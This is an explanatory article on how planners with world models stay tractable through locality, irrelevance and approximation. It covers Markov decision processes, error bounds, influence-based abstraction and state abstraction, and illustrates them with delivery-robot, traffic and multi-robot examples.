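# Locality, irrelevance and approximation: the assumptions that make planning with a world model feasible

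## Planning with a world model, and why a complete model is out of reach

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. An agent (a robot, a program, a person) has a *world model*, a representation of how the state of the world changes given the agent's actions. A *planner* is a procedure that uses the model to predict the results of several possible courses of action, compares them and picks one. The agent then acts, observes what happened and plans again if necessary.

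Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea of planning with a world model to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. The model has to be small-scale because no agent can simulate everything. Practical planners therefore often rely on three simplifying assumptions: that distant events will not affect the plan, that the agent can ignore details with no bearing on its goal, and that a simpler model will predict almost as well as an accurate one.

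An agent can also select actions without planning, and *Computational Models of Planning* (Geffner, 2013) describes two ways to do so. In the first, a programmer hardwires the responses, such as having an office robot back up whenever it gets too close to a wall. Programmers rarely foresee every situation, so the resulting systems tend to be brittle. In the second, the agent learns its responses by trial and error. Planning instead computes the response from a model of the situation and the goal, which requires computation but lets the agent handle situations that nobody anticipated.

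### Markov decision processes

The standard formal setting for planning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and usually a discount factor. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), explains these parts with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. A state describes the robot's world at one moment, including where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether someone wants coffee. Each such feature is a *state variable*. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. A move to the adjacent room might succeed 90% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 10%. The probabilities also cover events outside the robot's control, such as mail arriving with probability 0.2 at each step.

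"Markov" means that the present state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future. A modeller can usually meet this condition by adding more information to the description of the state. For example, if the robot must not leave mail undelivered for over ten minutes, the modeller adds the waiting time to the state, which increases the number of states in the model.

Rewards are numbers that the agent collects at each step. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps away is worth about 5.9 today. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, for example "if the robot has coffee and is in the office, hand it over; if it has coffee and is elsewhere, move clockwise". The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected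 discounted sum of rewards from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s.

A policy that earns 1 on every step forever has a value of 10 when γ = 0.9, and of 100 when γ = 0.99. Those two numbers are also the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. One way to see where the formula comes from is to read discounting as a risk of stopping. As *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) sets out, a discounted process is equivalent to an undiscounted one that ends with probability 1−γ at each step, and such a process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. "Roughly" deserves some respect here. At γ = 0.9 the rewards after the tenth step still carry about 35% of the total weight, and it takes 44 steps to bring the remainder below 1%. (The name is not standard, either: *Bridging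 RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses it for a different quantity.)

How far ahead an agent looks can change what it should do now. In a simplified version of the office problem, Boutilier and colleagues let the robot fetch and deliver either mail or coffee, with no discounting. Mail delivery always works and from then on earns 1 per step. Coffee delivery works three times in ten and from then on earns 3 per step. With two steps left, the robot has time to fetch one thing and try once to deliver it. Mail is then worth 1 and coffee 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the robot should fetch the mail. With three steps left, it can retry a failed coffee delivery, and an early success earns the reward for two steps. Coffee is then worth 2.43 and mail 2, so the robot should fetch the coffee.

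The discount factor γ can have the same effect, and not always in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a fork in which one branch gives a reward of 50 and then, one step later, a reward of −50. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is near 0 when γ is near 0 or 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5. The best policy takes the branch only at intermediate values of γ. A modeller who lowers γ only to reduce the computation needed for planning may therefore get a policy that is optimal for a different problem.

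### Too many states, too many plans

Given an MDP, a planner can in principle find the best policy exactly. One classic method, value iteration, keeps a table with one number for each state. It starts from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replaces every entry with

V(s) ← max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The entries converge on the values of the best policy, and the best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum. A sweep through the table takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a computer scientist that counts as efficient.

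The trouble is that a world with n yes-or-no state variables has 2ⁿ states. Geffner notes that 30 variables make 1,073,741,824 states, and 100 make more than 10³⁰. At ten million states per second, generating all the states for 100 variables would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years, roughly 300,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

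A planner could skip the table and search forward from the present state, trying out sequences of actions. This leads to a second combinatorial explosion, because with b actions available at every step there are bᵈ sequences of length d. Four actions over 20 steps give about 1.1 trillion sequences, which would take 30 hours to try at ten million per second. Over 40 steps, the same search would take nearly four billion years.

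Each method avoids the other's problem to some extent. The table merges all the sequences that lead to the same state, and forward search never considers states that the agent cannot reach. But no known method avoids both problems in general. Boutilier and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Tom Bylander that planning is PSPACE-complete even when every action has only one possible outcome and the agent knows its starting state. No efficient general algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems. If the agent sees only part of the state and the horizon is infinite, finding even a near-optimal policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

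These are worst-case results, and Geffner is right to warn against reading too much into them. They rule out a planner that solves every problem quickly, but modern planners still solve a great many problems quickly, including problems their developers have never seen. To do this, they need some structure in the problem that lets them ignore most of it.

### An agent smaller than its world

The model discussed so far has been too large to search, but an agent in the real world cannot even store a complete model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of the environment she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

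Emmy's difficulty is worse than a shortage of memory, because a complete model of her world would have to include both her and the model itself. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay in the same series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The essay also describes a case in which no model can be accurate, however large the agent is. Someone tries to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and intend to build a different route.

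MIRI grants that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions of its universe, since a short description can generate a very large world. Such an agent would in one sense have the right model, but it could work out the model's consequences only very approximately, so having the model would help it little in planning.

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has its own version of this idea. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or its values. Javed presented it in a 2023 talk, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises, and the two published it in 2024. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) use the phrase "small agent, big world" and conclude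 that such an agent has reason to keep learning because it cannot store everything it might need.

"For many problems" makes this an empirical claim, so one could object that a bigger computer would remove the limit. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) answers this objection by defining the agent as part of the environment. The environment is a computer that can run any algorithm, made of identical cells that each respond only to a few others. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares in which each square's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a program running on a finite patch of the grid. The patch is its memory, so its capacity is finite, and some patterns of behaviour are beyond its capacity however large the patch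 is.

The authors then prove that an agent of this kind does worse if it ever stops learning, provided that it aims for what they call interactivity (roughly, behaviour that is complex yet predictable from the agent's own past). This result depends heavily on that aim, which is designed to reward continual adaptation. The result about capacity follows almost directly from the set-up. Neither result shows how much a delivery robot loses by planning with a small model, since the loss depends on the delivery.

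### Doing without a model

One response to these difficulties is to give up on models. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU could answer questions about a tabletop of toy blocks using a hand-built model of them, but as Quanta Magazine recounts, hand-built models did not scale to more realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned the approach, asserting that "the world is its own best model". For example, a robot that can look at a door does not need to predict whether it is open. Brooks's position was perhaps less absolute than its reputation. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, named after Brooks's own paper, quotes Brooks as later remarking that critics often took the paper to advocate no representation whatsoever.

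Looking works well when the agent can look before it has to choose, so it works badly when the door is at the far end of one of two long corridors. Quanta Magazine also reports an experiment by researchers at Harvard and MIT on a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having a coherent map. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, whereas a consistent street map would have let it find a way round. Doing without a model may also be harder than Brooks supposed, since *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows how to extract one from the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent.

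### A robot in a building of 100 rooms

The other response is to keep the model and make it small. Consider a delivery robot in a building of 100 rooms, each with a door that is open or closed and a light that is on or off. A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of all 200 doors and lights, which gives 100 × 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶². The model is easy to store, because 207 bits are enough to write down any one state and the rules for doors and lights would fit on a page, but no computer will ever fill in a table with an entry for every state.

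Suppose the robot now has to deliver a parcel to a nearby room. It can ignore distant doors and model only the ten in the neighbourhood. It can also ignore the lights, because it can find its way in the dark. Seven of the ten doors are almost always open, so it can assume that they are. These simplifications leave only three doors to track, which makes the model small enough for a pocket calculator to handle.

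| Model | What can vary | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Whole building | position, 100 doors, 100 lights | 100 × 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶² |
| Ten nearby rooms only | position, 10 doors, 10 lights | 10 × 2²⁰ ≈ 10 million |
| …without the lights | position, 10 doors | 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 |
| …with seven doors fixed as open | position, 3 doors | 10 × 2³ = 80 |

The first cut relies on *locality*, the assumption that events far from the agent in the network of causes cannot affect the plan much within its horizon. The second relies on *irrelevance*. A detail is irrelevant to a goal if the agent can drop it without changing which action is best. The third relies on a *favourable approximation*, a simpler model that is wrong in known ways but reduces the plan's value only slightly.

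The reduction from each assumption depends on the order in which they are applied, so the table does not rank them. Locality appears to account for nearly all of the reduction only because it comes first. If the robot had started by dropping all 100 lights, irrelevance would have divided the number of states by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. People who build models have always made such cuts. Boutilier and colleagues note that analysts in operations research often build models by hand and omit features they consider irrelevant. The task is harder in AI planning, where the system must make the cuts automatically for users who lack the analysts' expertise.

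The three assumptions are easy to confuse because they all shrink the model. Locality leaves out places, irrelevance leaves out features, and approximation keeps a feature but represents it slightly inaccurately. For example, the 80-state model leaves out the building's lights, so switching one on or off cannot make it false. But it represents the seven doors as open, so it becomes false if someone shuts one.

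## Locality: simulating only nearby events

The delivery robot could leave out 90 of the building's 100 rooms because they were far away. The usual way to define "far away" is to draw the world as a network. Each state variable is a node, and a link joins two variables if the present value of one can directly affect the next value of the other. The distance between two variables is the smallest number of links that connects them. The world is local in the strict sense if the next value of every variable depends only on the present values of that variable and its neighbours, and on any action an agent takes at that node.

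Two parts of a system can be linked without being physically close. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) describe a wireless network in which two users are neighbours if they can reach the same access point, because neither gets through if both transmit to it at once. In their epidemic example, a person's chance of infection depends on how many of the person's contacts are ill. In their traffic example, the queue on a road depends on the queues and traffic lights on the roads that feed it.

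If a single variable records a moving robot's position, that variable is linked to every door in the building, because any door might block the robot at some point. No two variables are then far apart. The modeller can restore the distances by giving each room its own variable, which records whether the robot is in that room. This variable depends only on the adjoining rooms, the doors between them and the robot's move, so a door 40 rooms away is about 40 links away.

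### The basic bound

Suppose the reward depends directly on only one variable, whose node we call home. The reward at step 0 depends only on the home variable. At step 1 it can also depend on that variable's neighbours, and at step 2 on their neighbours. Influence travels at most one link per step, so a variable k links from home cannot affect the reward before step k.

Now take a model that keeps every variable within k links of home and replaces everything farther out with arbitrary fixed values. At steps 0 to k, a policy collects exactly the same expected rewards in this model as in the world. From step k+1 on, the model could be completely wrong. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error at step t changes the policy's value by at most γᵗ, and the total error is at most

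γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + γᵏ⁺³ + … = γᵏ⁺¹/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and k = 40, this error comes to about 0.13 for a single policy, where the highest possible value is 10. A planner that compares many policies can lose twice as much, about 0.27, because the model's estimate may be 0.13 too high for the chosen policy and 0.13 too low for the best one.

The derivation is very general because it uses only the shape of the network and no probabilities. But it assumes that every agent acts on nearby information. If another robot checks a camera at the far end of the building before it moves, the network has to include the camera feed as a link. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) therefore states the result for policies under which each agent's action depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. The links needed also depend on the length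 of a time step. If a person can cross one room per second and each time step is a minute, each room needs links to everything within 60 rooms.

The bound helps more when the number of nodes within reach grows slowly with distance. On a grid where each cell has four neighbours, 3,281 cells lie within 40 steps of home. In a social network where each person leads to ten new people, about a million people can be within six steps.

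| Network | Links kept from home | Variables in the model | Bound on the error (γ = 0.9, maximum value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 40 | 81 | 0.13 |
| Grid | 40 | 3,281 | 0.13 |
| Grid | 6 | 85 | 4.8 |
| Ten new contacts each | 6 | about 1,000,000 | 4.8 |

A planner for the social network would thus have to simulate a million people and could still be wrong about nearly half of the value. Real circles of friends overlap, so the true number of people is smaller, but not by enough to help. Strict locality makes the size of the model independent of the size of the world, but the model can still be very large. Even for the grid, if each of the 3,281 cells has two possible values, the local model has 2³²⁸¹ states, a number with 988 digits.

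### Influence that fades with distance

The basic bound assumes the worst case, in which an influence arrives at full strength however many links it has crossed. Many influences weaken along the way. For example, a traffic jam five junctions away usually adds a few cars here rather than causing another jam.

Qu, Wierman and Li capture this with what they call the *exponential decay property*. Take two situations that are identical within distance k of some node and differ in any way at all beyond it. The property holds if the expected discounted reward at that node differs between the two by at most

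c ρᵏ⁺¹,

where c is a constant and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Qu and colleagues prove that, with discounting, every network of the strict kind has this property with ρ = γ and, for rewards up to 1, c = 1/(1−γ). That is the basic bound again. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), on learning policies for networked systems, still uses this version to justify leaving out distant nodes.

Qu and colleagues show that ρ is smaller than γ, which tightens the bound, if the effect of each node's starting conditions fades quickly. If, under every policy, the gap between a node's state probabilities at step t and their long-run values is at most μᵗ, then ρ = γμ and c = 2/(1−γμ). With γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, keeping four links gives a bound of about 0.07. A model of 41 grid cells then has a better guarantee than the earlier model of 3,281 cells. If each cell has two values, the smaller model still has about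 two trillion states, but the number of states in the larger one is 988 digits long.

Forgetting is a strong condition, and it has to hold under any policy the agents might follow. Room temperatures probably meet it, but a door that stays locked until someone unlocks it does not, because its state may be unchanged after a thousand steps. Qu and colleagues leave open which local rules produce forgetting that is fast enough.

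Where influence fades with distance, an agent can estimate its future rewards from a table that covers only its neighbourhood, the agents within k links, with an error of at most c ρᵏ⁺¹. In Qu and colleagues' learning algorithm, each agent learns this table as if its neighbourhood were the whole network. It then adjusts its policy to raise the estimated rewards of the agents in its neighbourhood, since its actions hardly affect anyone farther away. The computation required grows with the size of the largest neighbourhood, not with the total number of agents.

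All of this depends at least partly on discounting. As γ approaches 1, the factor 1/(1−γ) grows without limit and the basic bound becomes useless. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) covers the case with no discounting, where agents maximise their average reward per step. Such problems are intractable in the worst case, but the paper proves exponential decay for a large class of networks. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition. Each node has a set of numbers, from 0 to 1, that measure how far a change in each neighbour, or in the node's own state and action, can shift the probabilities of the node's next state. If these numbers add up to at most ρ at every node, with ρ below 1, influence shrinks by a factor of ρ per link.

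A grid cell with four neighbours at 0.15 each and its own effect at 0.2 has a sum of 0.8, which meets the condition. Ten neighbours at 0.15 add up to 1.5, which does not. A node with many neighbours can therefore lose the guarantee even when each neighbour has little influence. The influence may still fade in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a case where agents did worse when they looked farther. They simulated lines and grids of up to 64 machines whose breakdown rates depended on the condition of adjacent machines, and a learning agent at each machine decided when to pay for maintenance. With 16 numerical features to describe its surroundings, an agent on a line earned an average reward of 0.676 per step when it looked one link away, but only 0.392 when it looked three links away, because 16 features were too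 few to describe the larger neighbourhood. The disadvantage disappeared with 32 features on lines and 64 on grids.

Accurate local values also do not guarantee a good joint plan. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, two agents both earn 2 if they both choose action a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If each currently chooses a less than a third of the time, either agent on its own does better by choosing b more often, so they settle on b and a reward of 1. Each has judged its own situation correctly, but to earn 2 they would have to change together.

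### Short horizons, sparse networks and other neighbours of the idea

Locality is different from a short planning horizon, though the two are easy to confuse because the basic bound relies on discounting. A planner that looks only two steps ahead still has to model a distant switch if that switch can cut the power everywhere. Distant rooms can be ignored, even over a very long horizon, if their influence dies out before it reaches the planner.

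A network can have few connections and still lack locality. If one switch controls 1,000 lamps, the network has 1,001 nodes and 1,000 links, the same as a corridor of 1,001 rooms. But any two lamps are only two links apart, while the ends of the corridor are 1,000 links apart.

*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) uses "locality" in yet another sense. Its "plan locality" means that an AI agent's next step is often predictable from its current one, so it concerns the agent's sequence of plans rather than distance in the world. In one set of household-style tasks, agents that had just gone to grasp an object went on to put it into a container 59.7% of the time. An agent can store such patterns and avoid calling a language model at every step. But agents that only replayed stored patterns did worse than agents that planned with GPT-5, because stored patterns can miss changes in the world,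 such as another agent having already taken the object. The AgenticCache system keeps a language model running in the background to correct the stored patterns.

*Locally Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Merlin, Parikh and colleagues, uses locality in a sense closer to the one meant here. It proposes a model for robots, the *locally observable Markov decision process*, in which an object is completely unknown while it is out of sensor range and completely known once the robot is close enough. The *locality* of an object is the set of states from which the robot can observe it.

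Suppose a robot has to make a peanut butter and jam sandwich in a kitchen where all the cupboards are closed. An ordinary forward planner must consider every possible arrangement of ingredients and obstacles. Merlin and colleagues designed a planner that works backwards from the goal. When a step needs the jam and its location is unknown, the planner inserts the action "find the jam" and postpones the details. During execution, the robot opens cupboards until it sees the jam, and only then plans how to get the jam past any obstacles in front of it.

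The approach saves the planner from reasoning about cupboards that the robot will never need to open. It depends on objects staying where the robot last saw them, so Merlin and colleagues assume that no other agent is present. That assumption does not hold in a shared kitchen, where other people move things. Their tests were preliminary. They timed the planner in simulated kitchens with varying numbers of cupboards and obstacles but did not yet compare it with other planners.

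### Replacing the outside world with a prediction

Ignoring everything beyond distance k can be a poor idea even when simulating a small region. For example, a simulator of a single road junction has to generate arriving cars. If it leaves out the rest of the city and the cars arrive in an unrealistic pattern, an agent that learns to control the lights perfectly in the simulator may control them badly on the street.

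*Influence-based abstraction*, which Frans Oliehoek, Stefan Witwicki and Leslie Kaelbling introduced in 2012, replaces the outside world with a summary of it. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2021) illustrates the method with a rover on another planet. The rover drives towards a target, and a satellite sometimes sends it a route plan that makes each move more likely to succeed. The method has four steps.

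1. Choose the local variables. They must include everything that directly affects the agent's observations and reward. For the rover, these are its position and whether it has a route plan.
2. Find the *influence sources*, meaning the outside variables that act directly on the local ones. The only one here is the satellite's decision to send a plan. The satellite's battery charge matters to the rover too, but only through that decision.
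3. Learn to predict the influence sources from the local history. The rover needs the record of when plans were and were not available.
4. Simulate only the local region. At each step the simulator draws a value for the influence sources from the predictor and then computes the next local state with an accurate local model.

The third step needs a history because the local state is no longer Markov once the outside variables are removed. If the rover has received no plan for a long time, the satellite's battery may be flat, so a new plan is less likely to arrive. The record of past plans at least partly makes up for the missing battery variable.

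Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling proved that if the prediction gives the true probabilities of the influence sources for every local history, the best policy in the small model is as good as the best policy for an agent that plans with the full model and sees the same things. This result is much stronger than the basic bound because it holds at any distance and for any strength of influence. But a yes-or-no record over 30 steps has about a billion possible histories, and computing the right probability for each may itself be hard. In practice, people train a neural network on examples from a full simulator and accept some error.

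In influence-based abstraction, the modeller usually chooses in advance which region to simulate. Envelope methods and non-uniform abstraction instead vary what the planner represents from one part of the problem to another.

### What local simulators achieved

He, Suau and Oliehoek (2020), in *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments*, tested whether planning can work better with a fast but slightly inaccurate simulator than with a slow, accurate one. Their planner picks an action by simulating many random futures from the current situation and averaging the results, so the quality of its choices depends on how many futures it can simulate.

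One test was a game called Grab A Chair. Players sit in a ring with a chair between each pair of neighbours. At every step, each player reaches for the chair on the left or the right and gets it only if the neighbour on that side has not reached for it too. A given player's two neighbours are the influence sources, and the other players affect that player only through them. He and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 games to predict the neighbours' choices. They then ran the planner with 1,000 simulations per step in games with 5 to 129 players. It earned about as much reward with the local simulator as with the full one. With the full simulator, the time per step rose steeply as players were added, while with the local one it hardly rose at all. The local simulator was slower when there were only a few players, because running the network took longer than simulating all of them.

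In the other test, the planner controlled the central traffic light of a grid of nine junctions under a time limit. The local simulator ran more than twice as many simulations in the same time, and the planner kept traffic moving better with it. The advantage shrank as the time limit grew, as one would expect if it came from speed.

He and colleagues also varied how strongly the neighbours mattered. In a version of the chair game, two players who reach for the same chair each get it with some probability p. When p is high, the neighbours' choices make little difference, so errors in predicting them have little effect. The same predictor left a larger gap between the local and the full simulator when p was low.

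*Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea to train policies by reinforcement learning. One agent controlled a single junction in a grid of 25. Another was one of 36 robots in a warehouse. Each robot fetches items from the shelves around its own five-by-five square and shares each shelf with a neighbour. Both agents learned to perform as well as agents trained in the full simulator, in about a third of the time.

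More surprisingly, agents at the junction did as well or nearly as well when Suau and colleagues replaced the neural network predictor with a fixed 10% chance that a car would arrive in each lane at each step. This happened to match the probability used in the full simulator, and with a 50% chance the agents did worse. In the warehouse, a fixed probability reduced performance slightly. The other robots always go for the oldest item first, so an item that has waited a long time is likely to vanish soon. Agents trained with the learned predictor could learn this and leave such items alone.

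These are small simulated worlds, and in each the researchers could collect training data from a full simulator. Without one, the data must come from the real system. Still, the results support the assumption that the outside world often affects a region through a few variables, and that a rough forecast of those can be good enough. This version of the locality assumption is more useful than ignoring whatever is far away.

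How rough is a question that Congeduti and colleagues tried to answer with a theorem. Let h be the number of steps, R the largest reward in absolute value, and ε the predictor's worst error over all times and local histories. (The error adds up the differences between predicted and true probabilities. A forecast of 60% for a plan when the truth is 55% is off by 0.05 on "plan" and 0.05 on "no plan", so the error is 0.1.) The value loss from planning with the predictor is then at most

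2h²Rε.

The bound on the loss grows with the square of the horizon because the predictor can make an error at each of h steps, and each error can reduce the rewards at every later step. Over 30 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 180, although no policy can earn more than 30. To guarantee a loss below 3, the forecast would have to be within a tenth of a percentage point for every possible history, even those that almost never occur.

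So the theorem is mainly reassurance that the loss goes to zero as the predictor improves. Congeduti and colleagues consider the focus on the worst history too conservative and would prefer a bound based on the average history. Their experiments suggest the average is the better guide. In three simulated tasks (the rover, a four-junction traffic network and a fire-fighting problem), policies improved as the predictor's average error fell, and the rover's policy was close to optimal after about six passes through the training data.

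### When the agent's own policy changes

A learned predictor can stop working because the agent has improved. The training data come from an early policy, often a random one, and the predictor may learn patterns that only that policy produces.

In Suau and colleagues' junction example, long queues build up at the lights under random control. When a light turns green, the queue moves forward, and three steps later a new car appears at the edge of the simulated region. The network can learn the rule "a car arrives three steps after green", which is accurate as long as there are queues. But the agent then learns to prevent queues. The network still predicts a car three steps after each green, so the simulator adds cars that would not exist on the real road.

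In theory this should not happen. The full local history includes the agent's actions and their effects on the local cars, and given that history, the true probability of an arrival does not depend on which policy produced the history. But a small network trained on limited data learns a shortcut that works on its training examples instead of learning the full relationship.

Suau and colleagues propose withholding the misleading input. They look for a set of local variables that contains all the information in the history about the influence sources, and train the predictor on that set alone. At the junction, they used the positions of cars in the incoming lanes and left out the state of the lights. They prove that a predictor based on such a set stays valid when the policy changes, provided the agent's policy uses only local information. Finding the set requires either a map of which variables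 depend on which or some knowledge of the domain.

Withholding inputs does not help when the agent's actions change the outside world. In the traffic grid of He and colleagues, cars that leave the central junction affect the lights at the other junctions, which in turn affect the traffic that comes back. A much better policy may send out cars in a pattern that never occurred under random control, leaving the predictor with no relevant training examples. Suau and colleagues suggest retraining the predictor from time to time during learning, which requires more runs of the full simulator. They expect the problem to be mild in most cases, as it was in the two they tested, but He and colleagues warn that a predictor that fails on a rare input could be catastrophic in a critical system.

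### A lock, a phone call and a price

Suppose the building of 100 rooms has a security panel that locks every door at once when any door is forced. Even a door on the far side of the building is now only two links from the door in front of the robot, one to the panel and one back. The theorem still holds, but the most that the far door can matter rises from close to nothing to 0.9²/(1−0.9), or 8.1 out of 10.

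A hub of this kind is a serious problem for an algorithm like that of Qu and colleagues, whose computation grows with the size of the largest neighbourhood, because it puts every door in the neighbourhood of every other. It is a smaller problem for influence-based abstraction, which treats the panel as one more influence source. The robot then needs to forecast whether a lockdown will occur in the next few minutes, and it can make a usable forecast without simulating the 90 distant doors.

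A phone call can also undermine locality by adding a single link. In a corridor of 100 rooms, the last room is 99 links from the first and can change the value there by at most 0.0003. If someone in the last room can call the first, the distance falls to 1 and the limit rises to 9. A modeller who knows about a fixed line can add that link. A building where anyone can call anyone is harder to model, because every room is linked to every other, and deleting the rarely used links assumes that today's call will not be an unusual one. A predictor can learn how often the phone rings, but it will not predict a call that cancels the delivery if it has never observed one.

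A market price is a hub with thousands of inputs. Most traders have almost no effect on it, so a planner can ignore any one of them, but not all of them together. They may all sell on the same day, and the exponential decay property has to hold when everything beyond distance k changes at once. The planner should instead treat the price as an influence source and forecast it from its own past. That should work for a household choosing when to buy heating oil. For an investment fund whose orders are large enough to move the price, the price also depends on the agent's own policy, so a forecast based on a period when the fund traded small amounts can fail.

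### Modelling some of the neighbours

Sometimes an agent has too many direct neighbours to simulate, and they all matter. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that fight wildfires together but cannot communicate. The system is "open", meaning that robots drop out to refill their tanks and then return. Each robot has to guess how many others will be present and which fires they will choose. Recording whether each of 40 neighbours is present would alone multiply the number of states by about a trillion.

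Their solution comes from opinion polling. The robot models a random sample of its neighbours in detail, works out what share of the sample would fight each fire and assumes the same shares for the whole group. This is possible because only the number of robots of each type fighting a fire matters.

Eck and colleagues derive the sample size from standard polling statistics. With 50 neighbours of one type, a robot must model 34 of them to estimate each share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, or 18 to get within 0.2. These savings are not dramatic, but the required sample levels off as the group grows, and the same formula gives about 90 for a group of 1,000. Sampling is therefore much more attractive for a hub with very many similar neighbours than for a small team. It would work less well where one neighbour matters more than the rest, since a random sample may miss that neighbour.

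In simulations with up to 50 robots and five arrangements of fires, modelling fewer neighbours improved performance in four arrangements and reduced it in the simplest one. Each robot had a fixed planning time of 5 or 20 seconds, and it used the time saved by modelling fewer neighbours to simulate more possible futures.

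## Irrelevance: leaving out details that do not affect the goal

Locality gives the delivery robot a reason to leave out distant rooms, but not the lamp directly above it. The robot can leave out the lamp because its best move is the same whether the lamp is on or off.

Suppose a model keeps a group of state variables, X, and drops the rest, Y. In the strict sense, Y is irrelevant if the rewards and the next values of X depend only on the current values of X and the agent's action. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) proposes a looser definition, *policy irrelevance*, which requires only that, for each setting of X, a single action is best for every setting of Y. Anything irrelevant in the strict sense is also policy irrelevant. The looser definition lets an agent drop more variables, but a planner that relies on it can choose a bad plan.

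### Working backwards from the reward

A planner can find strictly irrelevant variables without solving the planning problem. It needs only a graph of which variables directly affect which others.

1. List the variables on which the reward directly depends.
2. For each variable on the list, add every variable that can directly affect its next value under some action.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
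4. Drop every variable that is not on the list.

Dropping the unlisted variables does not change the value of any action at any horizon. With one step left, the agent's reward depends only on listed variables. With two steps left, the next values of the listed variables matter too, but everything that affects those is also on the list. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, shrink MDPs automatically by removing irrelevant variables. Their method keeps every variable that can influence a relevant one, and its running time does not grow with the number of states. If the planner starts from every variable in the reward, it loses no value. It can also drop variables whose effect on the reward is small, which loses some value, and they compute an upper bound on the loss.

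Suppose the delivery robot already has the parcel on board, so its reward depends only on its position. Its next position depends on its current one and on the doors, because a closed door blocks it. Whether a door will be open depends on whether it is open now and on passers-by, who open and close doors at random. No other variable affects the reward, even indirectly, so the robot can leave all 100 lights out of its model. This reduces the number of states from 1.6 × 10⁶² for the whole building to 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³².

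Now suppose the robot steers by a camera and cannot cross a dark room. Its destination is the same, but its next position now depends on the lights, so the procedure adds all 100 lights back to the model. If motion sensors control the lights, the procedure also adds one variable per room for whether anyone is there. The model then has about 2 × 10⁹² states, far more than the original model had.

Changing the goal can have just as large an effect. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot with six state variables, which together make 400 states: its location (five values), the tidiness of the lab (five values), and four yes-or-no variables for whether mail is waiting, the robot has the mail, someone wants coffee, and the robot has the coffee. If the robot only has to bring coffee, the procedure keeps its location and the two coffee variables, which make 20 states. Tidying the lab needs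 25 states, coffee and mail together need 80, and all three duties together need all 400.

The procedure chooses one set of variables for the whole problem, so it keeps any variable that will matter at some point. Jong and Stone study a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. The procedure keeps the destination because it affects the reward, even though the destination does not affect where the taxi should drive until the passenger is on board.

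Jong and Stone showed that a program can discover this. They ran a learning algorithm on the task 25 times and tested statistically whether one action was best for all four destinations. With the passenger waiting in one corner of the grid, they found the destination irrelevant at every taxi location. With the passenger on board, the destination mattered everywhere except in four squares where the layout makes north a best move for every destination.

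### How much an abstraction must preserve

A model can also merge states without dropping any variables. Suppose two adjacent doors connect the same two rooms, each stays either open or closed, and the robot can use any open door. The model can merge the three states in which at least one door is open, although neither door is irrelevant.

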